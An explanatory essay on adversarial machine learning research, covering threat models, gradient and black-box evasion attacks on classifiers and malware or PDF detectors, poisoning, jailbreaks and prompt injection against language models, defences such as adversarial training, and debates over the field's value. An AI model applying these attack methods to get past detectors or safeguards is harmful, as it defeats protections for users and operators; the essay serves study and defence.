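# The practical and academic value of adversarial machine learning research

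## What adversarial machine learning research studies, and why

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. These systems get their behaviour from data, through a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights, or parameters) until the model gives mostly right answers on a set of examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. The field therefore includes altering a picture of a stop sign so that the model classifies it as a speed-limit sign, but not breaking into the server that runs the model, which is ordinary cybersecurity.

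In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training data to change what the trained model does. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues attacked the filter with messages full of dictionary words. After it trained on those messages, every word in the dictionary had a higher spam score, so the filter was more likely to mark legitimate mail as spam.

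Other attacks leave the training alone and target the finished model. They usually use adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately chosen or altered to make the model get them wrong. Researchers also call this evasion, a term from the field's early work on spam and malware, where attackers tried to avoid detection.

Any claim about an attack or a defence depends on a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A malware writer, for example, wants a scanner to pass a malicious program as harmless, and usually gains nothing if the scanner flags harmless programs. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of a model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box attacks are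 used mainly to test a system against the worst case.

The attacker's capabilities are the hardest part of a threat model to define. For images, researchers usually let the attacker make a bounded perturbation, which is a change to the input that stays below a fixed size, such as a few brightness levels per pixel. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a methods guide, explains the assumption behind the bound. A change that small should not alter what the picture shows, so if the model's answer changes, the model is at fault. The guide recommends that even researchers with no interest in security state a threat model, because without one nobody can design an experiment that could disprove a claim of robustness.

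### A gradient-based attack on a linear classifier

A gradient-based attack uses the model's own derivatives to compute which change to the input does most harm. The simplest model on which to see this is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and decides by the sign of the total:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The derivative of the score with respect to any one input is that input's weight. The gradient, which collects these derivatives, is the list of weights, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) note in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. An attacker with white-box access can read the weights directly. To reduce the score, the attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one.

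Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier gives each pixel a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. The image scores +1.5, which puts it in the positive class. An attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, about five steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, and no pixel is too close to black or white to be changed that much. Changing one pixel shifts the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. But if the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, every change lowers the score, and together they lower it by 0.0002 × 10,000 = 2. The score drops from +1.5 to −0.5, and the image changes class.

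The attack shifts the score so much mainly because the image has many pixels. With 100 pixels and the same weights, the same attack would move the score by only 0.02. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula, in which the shift equals the allowance per pixel times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the allowance per pixel stays fixed.

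The attack depends on the direction of each pixel's change as well as the number of pixels changed. If the attacker chose at random whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the small shifts would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.02, a hundredth of what the deliberate attack achieves. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail badly under attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a real linear model, a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They had to allow a much larger change, a quarter of the full brightness range per pixel, but people could still read the digits easily.

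A deep neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums with nonlinear steps between them, so its gradient differs from one input to the next. The attacker computes the gradient for a given input with backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues then takes a single step, changing every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. Other attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and bring the input back within the bound whenever it exceeds it.

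Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. That explanation is in doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces, significantly more than random directions do. The linear example shows how the attack works, but it may not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable to it.

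An attacker without access to a model's weights can often use a substitute model instead. In the procedure Biggio and colleagues describe, the attacker collects data similar to the target's likely training data, uses the target to label it, trains a substitute on the labeled data, and attacks the substitute. Many of the adversarial examples that fool the substitute also fool the target.

### Defences, and how researchers measure them

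The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a network that recognised digits, the network's error rate on inputs attacked with the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The model still gets 82.1% of the inputs right, but that figure covers only one attack. Researchers want to measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still gets right when an attacker can change each one in any way the threat model allows. Finding the exact worst change to an input usually takes too much computation, so they estimate robust accuracy using the strongest attacks they can, and a better attack could always lower the estimate.

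Carlini and colleagues put most weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence being tested. They think evaluating a defence against attacks that ignore it is of very limited use. Some defences scramble the model's gradients without removing the harmful inputs. Standard gradient-based attacks fail against these defences, which look strong until someone recovers the lost information by querying the model or computing the gradient of a different quantity. Carlini and colleagues also borrow a principle from cryptography, that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works, and that the defender may keep secret only something small and easy to replace, like a key.

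Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated bound alters the model's output, which avoids the contest between attack and defence. For the linear classifier above, the proof takes one line. The image scores +1.5, and changing each pixel by less than 0.015 moves the score by less than 0.015 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.5, so the score stays above zero. Such proofs are far harder for deep networks.

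### From spam filters to language models

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first work in adversarial machine learning to 2004. Many papers date the field from the later discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes could get a spam message past a linear filter without making it much harder to read. The method was the same as in the attack on the linear classifier, except that it changed words instead of pixels, starting with the words the filter weighted most heavily.

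Spammers were doing something similar by trial and error. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, reports that they added common English words and nonsense words to messages to confuse filters that relied on word statistics, and describes a perpetual "arms race". According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began to put their text inside images in 2005. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that read the text, and spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat the software. Meanwhile, researchers began to study attacks on learning systems more generally, and in 2006 Barreno and colleagues published a classification of such attacks, covering both training and use.

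In the early 2010s, some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade than linear ones. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and reported in 2013 that, against a nonlinear version, their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files they tried. Biggio and Roli point out that this strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple to test a nonlinear one. Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used a gradient-based attack that evaded nonlinear detectors and neural networks as well. They let the attack add content to a PDF file but not remove any, because a real attacker cannot feasibly remove content. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector.

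Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's classification. Biggio and Roli say the team expected to see large changes to the objects or the background. The changes were almost invisible, yet they made a well-known image network label a series of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". On handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but none correctly after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong. Networks with a different design, or trained on entirely different images, also misclassified some of the altered images.

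The two groups used similar mathematics for different purposes, and that difference still affects how people attack models. Biggio and Roli hold that searching for the smallest harmful change is a good way to measure a model's sensitivity. A security test should instead let the attacker use all the freedom the threat model allows, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works.

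Thousands of papers followed. Images suited the work because pixel values vary almost continuously and gradient methods apply to them directly. Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of the 2019 guide, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples until September 2025. The list had 13,697 entries, according to *New pages*, Waseda University's announcement of a successor list.

Attention has since moved to language models, although robustness to small changes in images remains largely unsolved (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*). A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection places instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model then follows them against its user's wishes. Poisoning also remains a concern,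 now in training data collected from much of the internet. Few of these attacks have a numerical limit like 0.02 per pixel, and many of the best are prompts that people write by hand.

### Three reasons for studying defences

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for wanting a model that resists attack. One is to stop a real adversary. Anyone who gains from a system's errors may try to cause them, and their examples include malware scanners, spam filters, ad blockers and voice assistants. They are less sure of the field's most popular example, the self-driving car that misreads a road sign, because few people would make money from causing that error. In these cases, the defender needs to protect a deployed system, a product in use in which the model is one component among filters, rules, logs and people. An attack that fools the model in isolation may not get past the rest of the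 system.

Another reason is to test a system's worst-case behaviour, which is useful even if no one ever attacks it. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so the system would almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An attacker who searches for failures may find it. If a capable attacker searches and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that the system will not fail by chance either.

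The remaining reason is to measure progress towards human abilities. Models match or exceed human accuracy on some tasks, yet small changes to the input can lower their accuracy to chance or below. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that models and people reach their decisions in different ways, which accuracy alone would not show. They add that some adversarial examples also seem to fool people who see an image only briefly.

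What counts as a fair test of a piece of research depends on its purpose. A defence for a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model needs a different evaluation from a study of how badly a car's vision system could fail. In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini listed three aims (general robustness, robustness to worst-case attack, and robustness to practical attack) and asked, "Who even is the adversary here?"

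People with different reasons for doing this research would judge the image whose score fell from +1.5 to −0.5 differently. For someone defending a product, the result matters if a person with a motive could make those changes and would not find it easier to do something cruder. Someone testing worst-case behaviour can ignore motive, but has to ask whether a limit of 0.02 per pixel covers the disturbances the system will meet. For someone comparing the model with people, the result is informative because a person would give the same answer before and after the changes.

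The dispute over the field's value is about which of these purposes the published work serves. Some researchers believe it protects deployed systems, some that it mainly shows how models work and fail, and some that much of it does neither. Rando and colleagues accept both security and scientific understanding as valid purposes, but ask that each paper state which one it is for.

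## The view that the research protects deployed systems

Some models have opponents who profit from their errors. The security case for adversarial machine learning research is that these opponents will look for errors and that keeping a model secret will not stop them for long, so researchers should find the weaknesses first. Nicholas Carlini, Battista Biggio and David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, have each argued parts of this case.

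### Models that people gain by fooling

In *Lessons from the Last 3000 Years of Adversarial Examples*, Evans (2018) lists spam filters, malware scanners, and detectors of network intrusions and fake accounts among the security uses of machine learning. Developers of such classifiers assume that the training examples represent the data the model will receive in use. This assumption fails when people who send spam or malware change it in response to the classifier.

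Many attackers are motivated by money. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how spammers make money on Facebook. Professional spammers link to counterfeit goods, or steal users' passwords and sell them. Each post earns very little, so they have to get a great many past Facebook's filters. Websites that depend on advertising also gain when an ad blocker fails to recognise an advert.

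Platforms also try to detect faked identities. Carlini's *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* shows a picture of Andrew Walz, a nonexistent person whom Twitter had verified as a candidate for Congress in 2020. A detector of computer-generated images labelled the picture fake, but labelled it real after an attack by Carlini and his co-author Farid.

### Why secrecy is a weak protection

A company cannot fully protect such a model by keeping everything about it secret. An attacker who can collect the model's answers can train a substitute on them and transfer attacks from it, as described earlier, and some attacks work without a substitute.

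Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, describes an attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. A program makes variants of a malicious file by deleting randomly chosen parts, replacing them, or inserting new ones, with material taken from harmless PDFs. It opens each variant in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader, inside an isolated virtual machine, to check that the file still does its damage. Then it keeps the variants that the detector scores as least malicious and repeats the process. In a test on 500 malicious files, one particular insertion was enough to get 162 of them past the detector. Evans reports that the attack can still work if the detector hides its score and returns only a verdict of malicious or harmless.

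A 2021 competition gave a similar result for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the entrants knew only that the seven detectors analysed a page's HTML. The top four teams got their pages past every detector, and the winners needed only 320 queries.

Carlini made another argument against secrecy in *The Adversarial Mind*, an early 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, when he worked at Google DeepMind. He argued that people trust AES, a standard encryption method, because its design is public and the whole field has tried and failed to break it for 20 years. A secret defence never earns that kind of trust, and secrecy makes its flaws harder to find without removing them.

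Secrecy does hinder attackers somewhat, though. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that in many systems ordinary users never learn what the model decided, or learn it only after a long delay. An attacker who gets no answers cannot use them to train a substitute model or guide a search. They therefore think researchers should also publish defences against attackers with limited knowledge. One of their reviewers took a position similar to the principle from cryptography, saying that researchers may build a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but that it should not depend on attackers not knowing how it works.

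### Finding the flaws first

The case for early research also rests on defenders having to act before attackers do. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that in most of the settings he has worked on, the defender has to commit to a design, which the attacker can then study for months. Often the defender cannot change it afterwards. A company that has published a model's weights, for example, cannot recall the copies. If researchers report a flaw before release, the company has to redesign the system, but after release the same flaw may also let attackers take something before the redesign is finished.

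Carlini adds that someone has to demonstrate easy attacks in public, because the people who mean to use them will not write papers about them. He thinks researchers can do this without arming anyone, if they stop at proving that an attack works. He says most security researchers already stop there, rather than spend a year turning a flaw into finished malware.

Biggio described his group's aims in a July 2022 Twitter discussion with staff of the security company Sophos, which Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. He said they wanted to show that some designs, such as deep learning applied to a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than others, and had never set out to defeat a complete antivirus product. A warning about an insecure design is most useful to a company that has not yet built its detector. However, neither Biggio nor Carlini estimates how much such a warning saves, and it saves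 nothing if no attacker would ever have used the flaw.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Finding a flaw early helps only if someone can build a good enough defence, and Carlini sets a high standard for that. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he said adversarial training usually achieves a robust accuracy of 50% or 60%, "maybe 70%". He called that good compared with zero, but said that to an attacker, 70% means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works".

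If each of four independent attempts fails with probability 0.7, all four fail with probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.76. For robust accuracy r and n independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − rⁿ.

| Robust accuracy | Chance of at least one success in 4 tries | Tries needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 7 |
| 70% | 76% | 13 |
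| 90% | 34% | 44 |
| 99% | 4% | 459 |

Even a model with 99% robust accuracy, far above Carlini's range, gives way to an attacker who can afford a few hundred tries.

Real attempts are often not independent. Robust accuracy is a share of inputs, so the 76% applies to an attacker who picks four different inputs at random. An attacker who needs one particular file to get through gains nothing by repeating the same attack on it. About 30% of such attackers would succeed, however many times they tried. The others would need a new method, which may exist, since robust accuracy is only an estimate based on known attacks.

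An attacker who can choose among inputs does better than 76%, because some are much easier to attack than others. Evans reports that an attack that only sends queries, tested on small photographs, needed about 60,000 queries per image on average but about 16,000 for the 20 easiest, and failed on some images after 256,000. Someone who wants any 20 successes can concentrate on the easy images. Choosing images by a simple rule took 1.3 times as many queries as the best possible choice, while choosing at random took almost four times as many.

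A defence that sometimes fails can still make attacks more expensive. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time needs about 3.3 attempts per success on average. If each attempt costs $1, the attack is profitable only when a success is worth more than $3.30. At 99% robust accuracy, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average, so a success must be worth more than $100, about 30 times as much.

Logging helps when the operator acts on it. If the operator closes an account after its first failed attempt, each account gives the attacker a 30% chance of success, and four attempts may require four accounts. If the operator notices only half of the failures, the chance of success before the account closes rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), about 46%. Neither measure does much against an attacker who can practise where the operator cannot see, on a purchased copy of a virus scanner or on a substitute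 model, and who submits only the version that worked.

### Evans's comparison with other kinds of security

In his 2018 talk, Evans compared an attacker's chance of success in machine learning with the chance in two older branches of security. Carlini repeats the comparison, crediting Evans, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, and adds the chance at which each field would call a defence broken. In cryptography, the attacker's chance is 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try, and a defence counts as broken if that rises to 2⁻¹²⁷. In computer systems, the chance is about 2⁻³² (one in 4.3 billion), and a defence counts as broken at 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million). In machine learning, the chance is 2⁻¹ (one in two), and a defence counts as broken at 2⁰, when the attack always works.

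Cryptographers worry even when an attack becomes just twice as effective because, as Carlini told Cognitive Revolution, "attacks only get better". After such a small improvement, they still have years to replace the cipher before anyone can break it in practice. Machine learning has no such margin, because one doubling takes an attack from succeeding half the time to succeeding every time.

A designer should therefore not make a model the only barrier where a single failure would be serious. An attacker with ten independent tries, each with a one in two chance of success, succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time. If each try has a 2⁻³² chance, that falls to about twice in a billion. Carlini thinks the most likely future is one in which models stay about as vulnerable as they were in early 2025 and people build systems that can tolerate their mistakes. He gives the example of an assistant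 that uses web pages on someone's behalf. Ordinary software outside the model can block typing into password boxes, whatever the model outputs. This rule makes the assistant less useful and misses password boxes built in an unusual way, but a prompt cannot override it.

The comparison does not show that attackers defeat half of all products that contain a model, because other parts of a product may stop them. The three numbers also measure different things. The cryptography figure is for a single guess at a key, while the machine learning figure is roughly how often an attack works after a good deal of computation. The cryptography figure also assumes that nobody finds a better attack than guessing. Carlini notes that AES has no general proof of security, only proofs that particular known attacks will fail and a long record of failed attempts to break it.

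Another difference, Carlini observes, is that a cipher only has to resist attack, whereas a model has to be useful first. A spam filter that stops half of disguised messages is still worth running, but nobody would use a cipher that exposed half the messages it encrypted.

### The economic objection

Practitioners object that most defences do not need margins like those of cryptography, because a defence only has to make an attack unprofitable. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that security measures are never foolproof, so their purpose is to raise the attacker's costs, and that a measure is worth buying only if it costs much less than the loss it prevents. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that 27% did not mention cost.

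Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at Sophos, applied the principle to adversarial examples in the exchange with Biggio. He thought a criminal's main expense was building a tool that produces many varied malicious files with no shared feature a security company could recognise, rather than the computation that fools the model. He bet that if criminals used most published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block the attacks within a few hours and the criminals would have to rewrite their tool. He also asked why the company should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detection.

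In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) described a simulated attack at Microsoft on systems that relied on machine learning, and concluded that traditional measures such as access control and permissions still did the most to protect them. The best defence from research was adversarial training. In slides for the RSA Conference (2019), a security industry meeting, Carlini noted that it made training 10 to 50 times slower, required small images and worked only against tiny changes.

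Researchers reply that future attackers may be stronger. Apruzzese and colleagues, who agree with the practitioners on much else, accept that nobody can rule this out. An attack that loses money today becomes profitable if its cost falls or if the model is used to protect something more valuable. Carlini tested one way the cost might fall, by asking language models to break published defences. He told Cognitive Revolution in early 2025 that they often succeeded when he had rewritten the defence as some 20 lines of clean code, but failed on the original, untidy code. He added that he could change his mind about the danger within a year or two if models improved quickly, so the failure is weak evidence about later models.

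In his reply to Berlin, Biggio accepted the economic framing and wrote that the goal of all these defences is "raising the bar for the attacker". Apruzzese and colleagues think both men had a point but were discussing different attackers. Berlin had in mind criminals who send out files in bulk and can be detected by the repetition. Many research papers describe an attacker who carefully prepares a single attack, which a company cannot count on detecting that way.

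The objection also leaves open whose profit and loss should count. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays a ransom after malicious software gets past a detector. The detector's maker may lose very little, because its contract usually protects it. A defence can therefore be a good investment overall even if it is a bad one for the company that would have to build it.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini argued that a defence can be useful by making attacks harder, even if it doesn't stop every attacker. He was discussing a public contest in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, invited people to jailbreak a defended model. The contest asked for a universal jailbreak, a single text that works on many forbidden requests. Anyone can copy such a text, including people who could never have written it. Carlini said that a defence that forces each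 attacker to find a new jailbreak for each request would not be enough to guard national secrets, but would stop the people who only copy.

He also conceded that even a superhuman generator of adversarial examples would not have done much harm at the time, because the security of most systems did not depend on a model's ability to resist them. The security case for the research is therefore strongest for spam filters, malware scanners and other models that attackers already have something to gain by fooling. For other systems, it depends on how much people come to entrust to models.

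## The view that its main value is understanding how models fail

Many published attacks on image classifiers would gain an attacker nothing, so security is a weak reason for studying them. Some researchers defend this work as a way to learn how models fail. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, Catherine Olsson (2019) distinguished between treating adversarial examples as a threat to real systems and treating them as an unsolved research problem. She thought machine learning experts usually knew the difference, but people in the media and in policy often missed it.

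Olsson drew on Abram Demski's contrast between research as an "intellectual puzzle" and research as an "instrumental strategy". Demski was writing about agent foundations, a theoretical field that studies how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Olsson noticed that researchers in agent foundations and adversarial machine learning ran into similar confusions when explaining why their work mattered. A reader of her post compared research problems of this kind to theoretical work, in which people ask how one could do something in principle. They make assumptions they know are false because the simplified question is easier to think about. One such assumption is that an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02.

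On this view, an adversarial example proves that a kind of failure exists. Carlini gave a well-known case in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers. A leading image model labelled a photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change, it labelled the photograph "guacamole" with 99% confidence. "No one is going to turn cats into guacamole," Carlini said, but he thought the mistake pointed to something fundamental about all machine learning models. One such photograph refutes the idea that a model with high test accuracy must recognise cats the way people do, whether or not anyone would profit from the error.

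OpenAI gave a related reason in a post on adversarial examples, describing them as a concrete AI safety problem that researchers could address in the short term but that was hard enough to need serious work. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that after a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. But they defend the problem as a warm-up for alignment. Getting a model to behave as people want across all possible images and texts may be even harder than getting it to see images as people do, so they hope that ideas for the smaller problem will carry over.

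Researchers have tried to find out how often a failure would happen without an attacker and why it happens, since proving that the failure exists answers neither question.

### Whether attacks predict accidents

In the same talk, Carlini supported the earlier argument that a system which withstands a capable attacker will not fail by chance either. He reasoned that an attacker could have caused any failure that chance would produce. He applied this to the fear that a model might happen to discover how to deceive its user, arguing that if someone tries to make this happen and fails, it should not happen by accident.

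The argument that a model which withstands an adversary will also withstand accidents has two conditions. First, the adversary must have been free to choose any input that chance might produce. Rain on a car's camera can change pixels by far more than 0.02, so a model that resists every change up to 0.02 may still fail in the rain. Second, the adversary must have searched well, and in published tests it often hasn't. Carlini described a defence from a leading security conference whose accuracy on a sample of images rose from 92% to 100% when its inventors attacked it. Taken at face value, this meant that no attacker could succeed, and so that accidents would not happen either. Carlini noticed that the attack was moving the images in the wrong direction. He changed one character of the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

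Even when both conditions hold, the argument works in one direction only. An attack that succeeds says little about accidents of the same size. The attack on the linear classifier from earlier lowered the score by 2, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by a hundredth as much. The standard deviation, which measures that typical shift, is

0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02

The image starts with a score of +1.5, so random changes would have to shift the score by 75 standard deviations to change the image's class. More than 8,750 of the 10,000 pixels would have to change in the harmful direction, which is like tossing a fair coin 10,000 times and getting more than 8,750 heads. The probability is below one in 10¹²⁰⁰.

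The attack is 100 times as effective as chance because 100 is the square root of the number of pixels. With a million pixels, the factor would be 1,000. Real networks are not linear, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested several network designs on images of many sizes and found that adversarial examples consistently became easier to construct as the number of inputs grew. If the linear case is any guide, a successful attack on a large image is especially poor evidence about accidental failures.

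An attack does give some information about how a model handles much larger random changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) discusses earlier work by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard and by Ford and colleagues, who argued that a classifier's robustness to attack is directly related to its robustness to random noise of a suitable scale. The linear classifier fits this pattern. An attacker needs to change each pixel by 0.015 to bring the score from +1.5 to zero. Random changes 50 times as large, 0.75 per pixel, change the class only about 2% of the time, if we let pixel values go beyond black and white. For an image with a score of +3, both figures would double. So an image that needs a smaller attack also fails at a lower level of noise, but noise of 0.75 per pixel would make the picture unrecognizable to a person as well.

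Accidental changes also aren't always random at each pixel. Suppose 6,000 of the classifier's weights are negative and 4,000 are positive, and a change in the light brightens every pixel by 0.02. The score falls by 0.0002 × 2,000 = 0.4, which is 20 times the typical effect of random changes and a fifth of the effect of the attack. Researchers have to test conditions such as light, fog and blur directly to learn how they affect a model.

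### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that models are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they have learned patterns that do predict the right answer but that small changes to the input can reverse. Earlier researchers had tended to regard adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the large number of inputs or by accidents of the training data.

They state the idea for a task with two classes, which carry the labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any number f(x) that one can compute from an input x, rescaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change that the attacker may make:

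useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Here δ stands for any change the threat model allows. Suppose dogs have the label +1 and cats −1, and a feature averages +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats. Its usefulness is 0.5. If an attacker can move the feature by at most 0.2, its worst-case usefulness is 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can move it by 0.8, its worst-case usefulness is −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unattacked data, so it does not favor robust features over fragile ones.

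Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they chose a target class at random, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinarily trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person nearly all the labels seemed wrong. They then trained a new network on this altered collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

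The changes were very small. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the square root of the sum of the squared changes could not exceed 0.5. Spread evenly, the largest allowed change is a little over two of the usual 256 brightness levels per number. If the changes had been meaningless noise, the new network should have scored about 10%, the score from guessing among ten classes. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs.

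Some of that accuracy could have come from faint traces of visible features, such as ears and fur, that the alterations may have added. Gabriel Goh found that a network can gain a small amount of accuracy from such traces. To address this, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment. Instead of choosing targets at random, they gave every photograph of a class the label of the next class in the list. Visible features now predicted the wrong answer, so a network that relied on the shape of a dog would give the next class's label to every dog in the test. The new network still scored 43.7% on unaltered photographs, so it must have learned a great deal from the tiny changes.

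The researchers also tried to remove the fragile features. For each photograph, they started from a different, randomly chosen photograph and altered it until an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the altered photograph the label of the photograph it now matched. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. Then they trained new networks on each collection without attacks.

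| Training | Accuracy without attack | Under changes up to 0.25 | Under changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, photographs rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, photographs rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

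Ordinary training on the right photographs gave a partly robust network, which suggests that much of the vulnerability comes from the data rather than the training method. But most of the adversarially trained network's robustness did not carry over, since the new network reached only 21.9%, compared with 70.9%.

The explanation also accounts for why many adversarial examples fool networks other than the one they were made for. Networks that train on similar data probably learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs from the second version of the experiment. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from those photographs.

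Useful but fragile features are one cause of vulnerability, but Preetum Nakkiran showed that they are not the only one. He constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that models will remain vulnerable as long as useful fragile features exist and nothing discourages models from using them.

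The result also makes it less clear what kind of failure an adversarial example is. Ilyas and colleagues call the phenomenon fundamentally human, because people choose which changes count as small. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a 2020 philosophy paper, suggests that people may miss these features because human eyesight is too coarse, or because people cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. The model still gives the wrong answer about the cat, but it may be relying on evidence that is usually sound. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect an explanation of such a model to be both faithful to it and meaningful to people.

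### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

No explanation of why adversarial examples exist is widely accepted, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025). Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposes one based on how networks store features. A layer with 20 units has room for 20 features that do not overlap. If most features are absent from any given input, the layer can represent many more by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates those that overlap with it.

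A network can tolerate a little interference, but an attacker can make many small amounts add up. Suppose a feature overlaps with 80 others by 0.1 each, and an attacker activates each of those 80 by 0.1. Each contributes 0.01, for a total of 0.8. If the signs were random, the total would typically be about 0.09. Superposition would therefore leave a network reliable on ordinary inputs but vulnerable to adversarial ones, much like the linear classifier.

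Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. In general, networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, though networks whose features paired up in opposite directions were less vulnerable than expected from this trend. They also found that adversarial training reduced superposition.

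Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is weaker because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They could only compare versions with different amounts of adversarial training and estimate superposition indirectly. To do this they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to rebuild a network's internal activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. An attack with many steps also raised the average number of active features in the last part of the network from 126 to 351. The one-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, so not every attack causes a large increase there.

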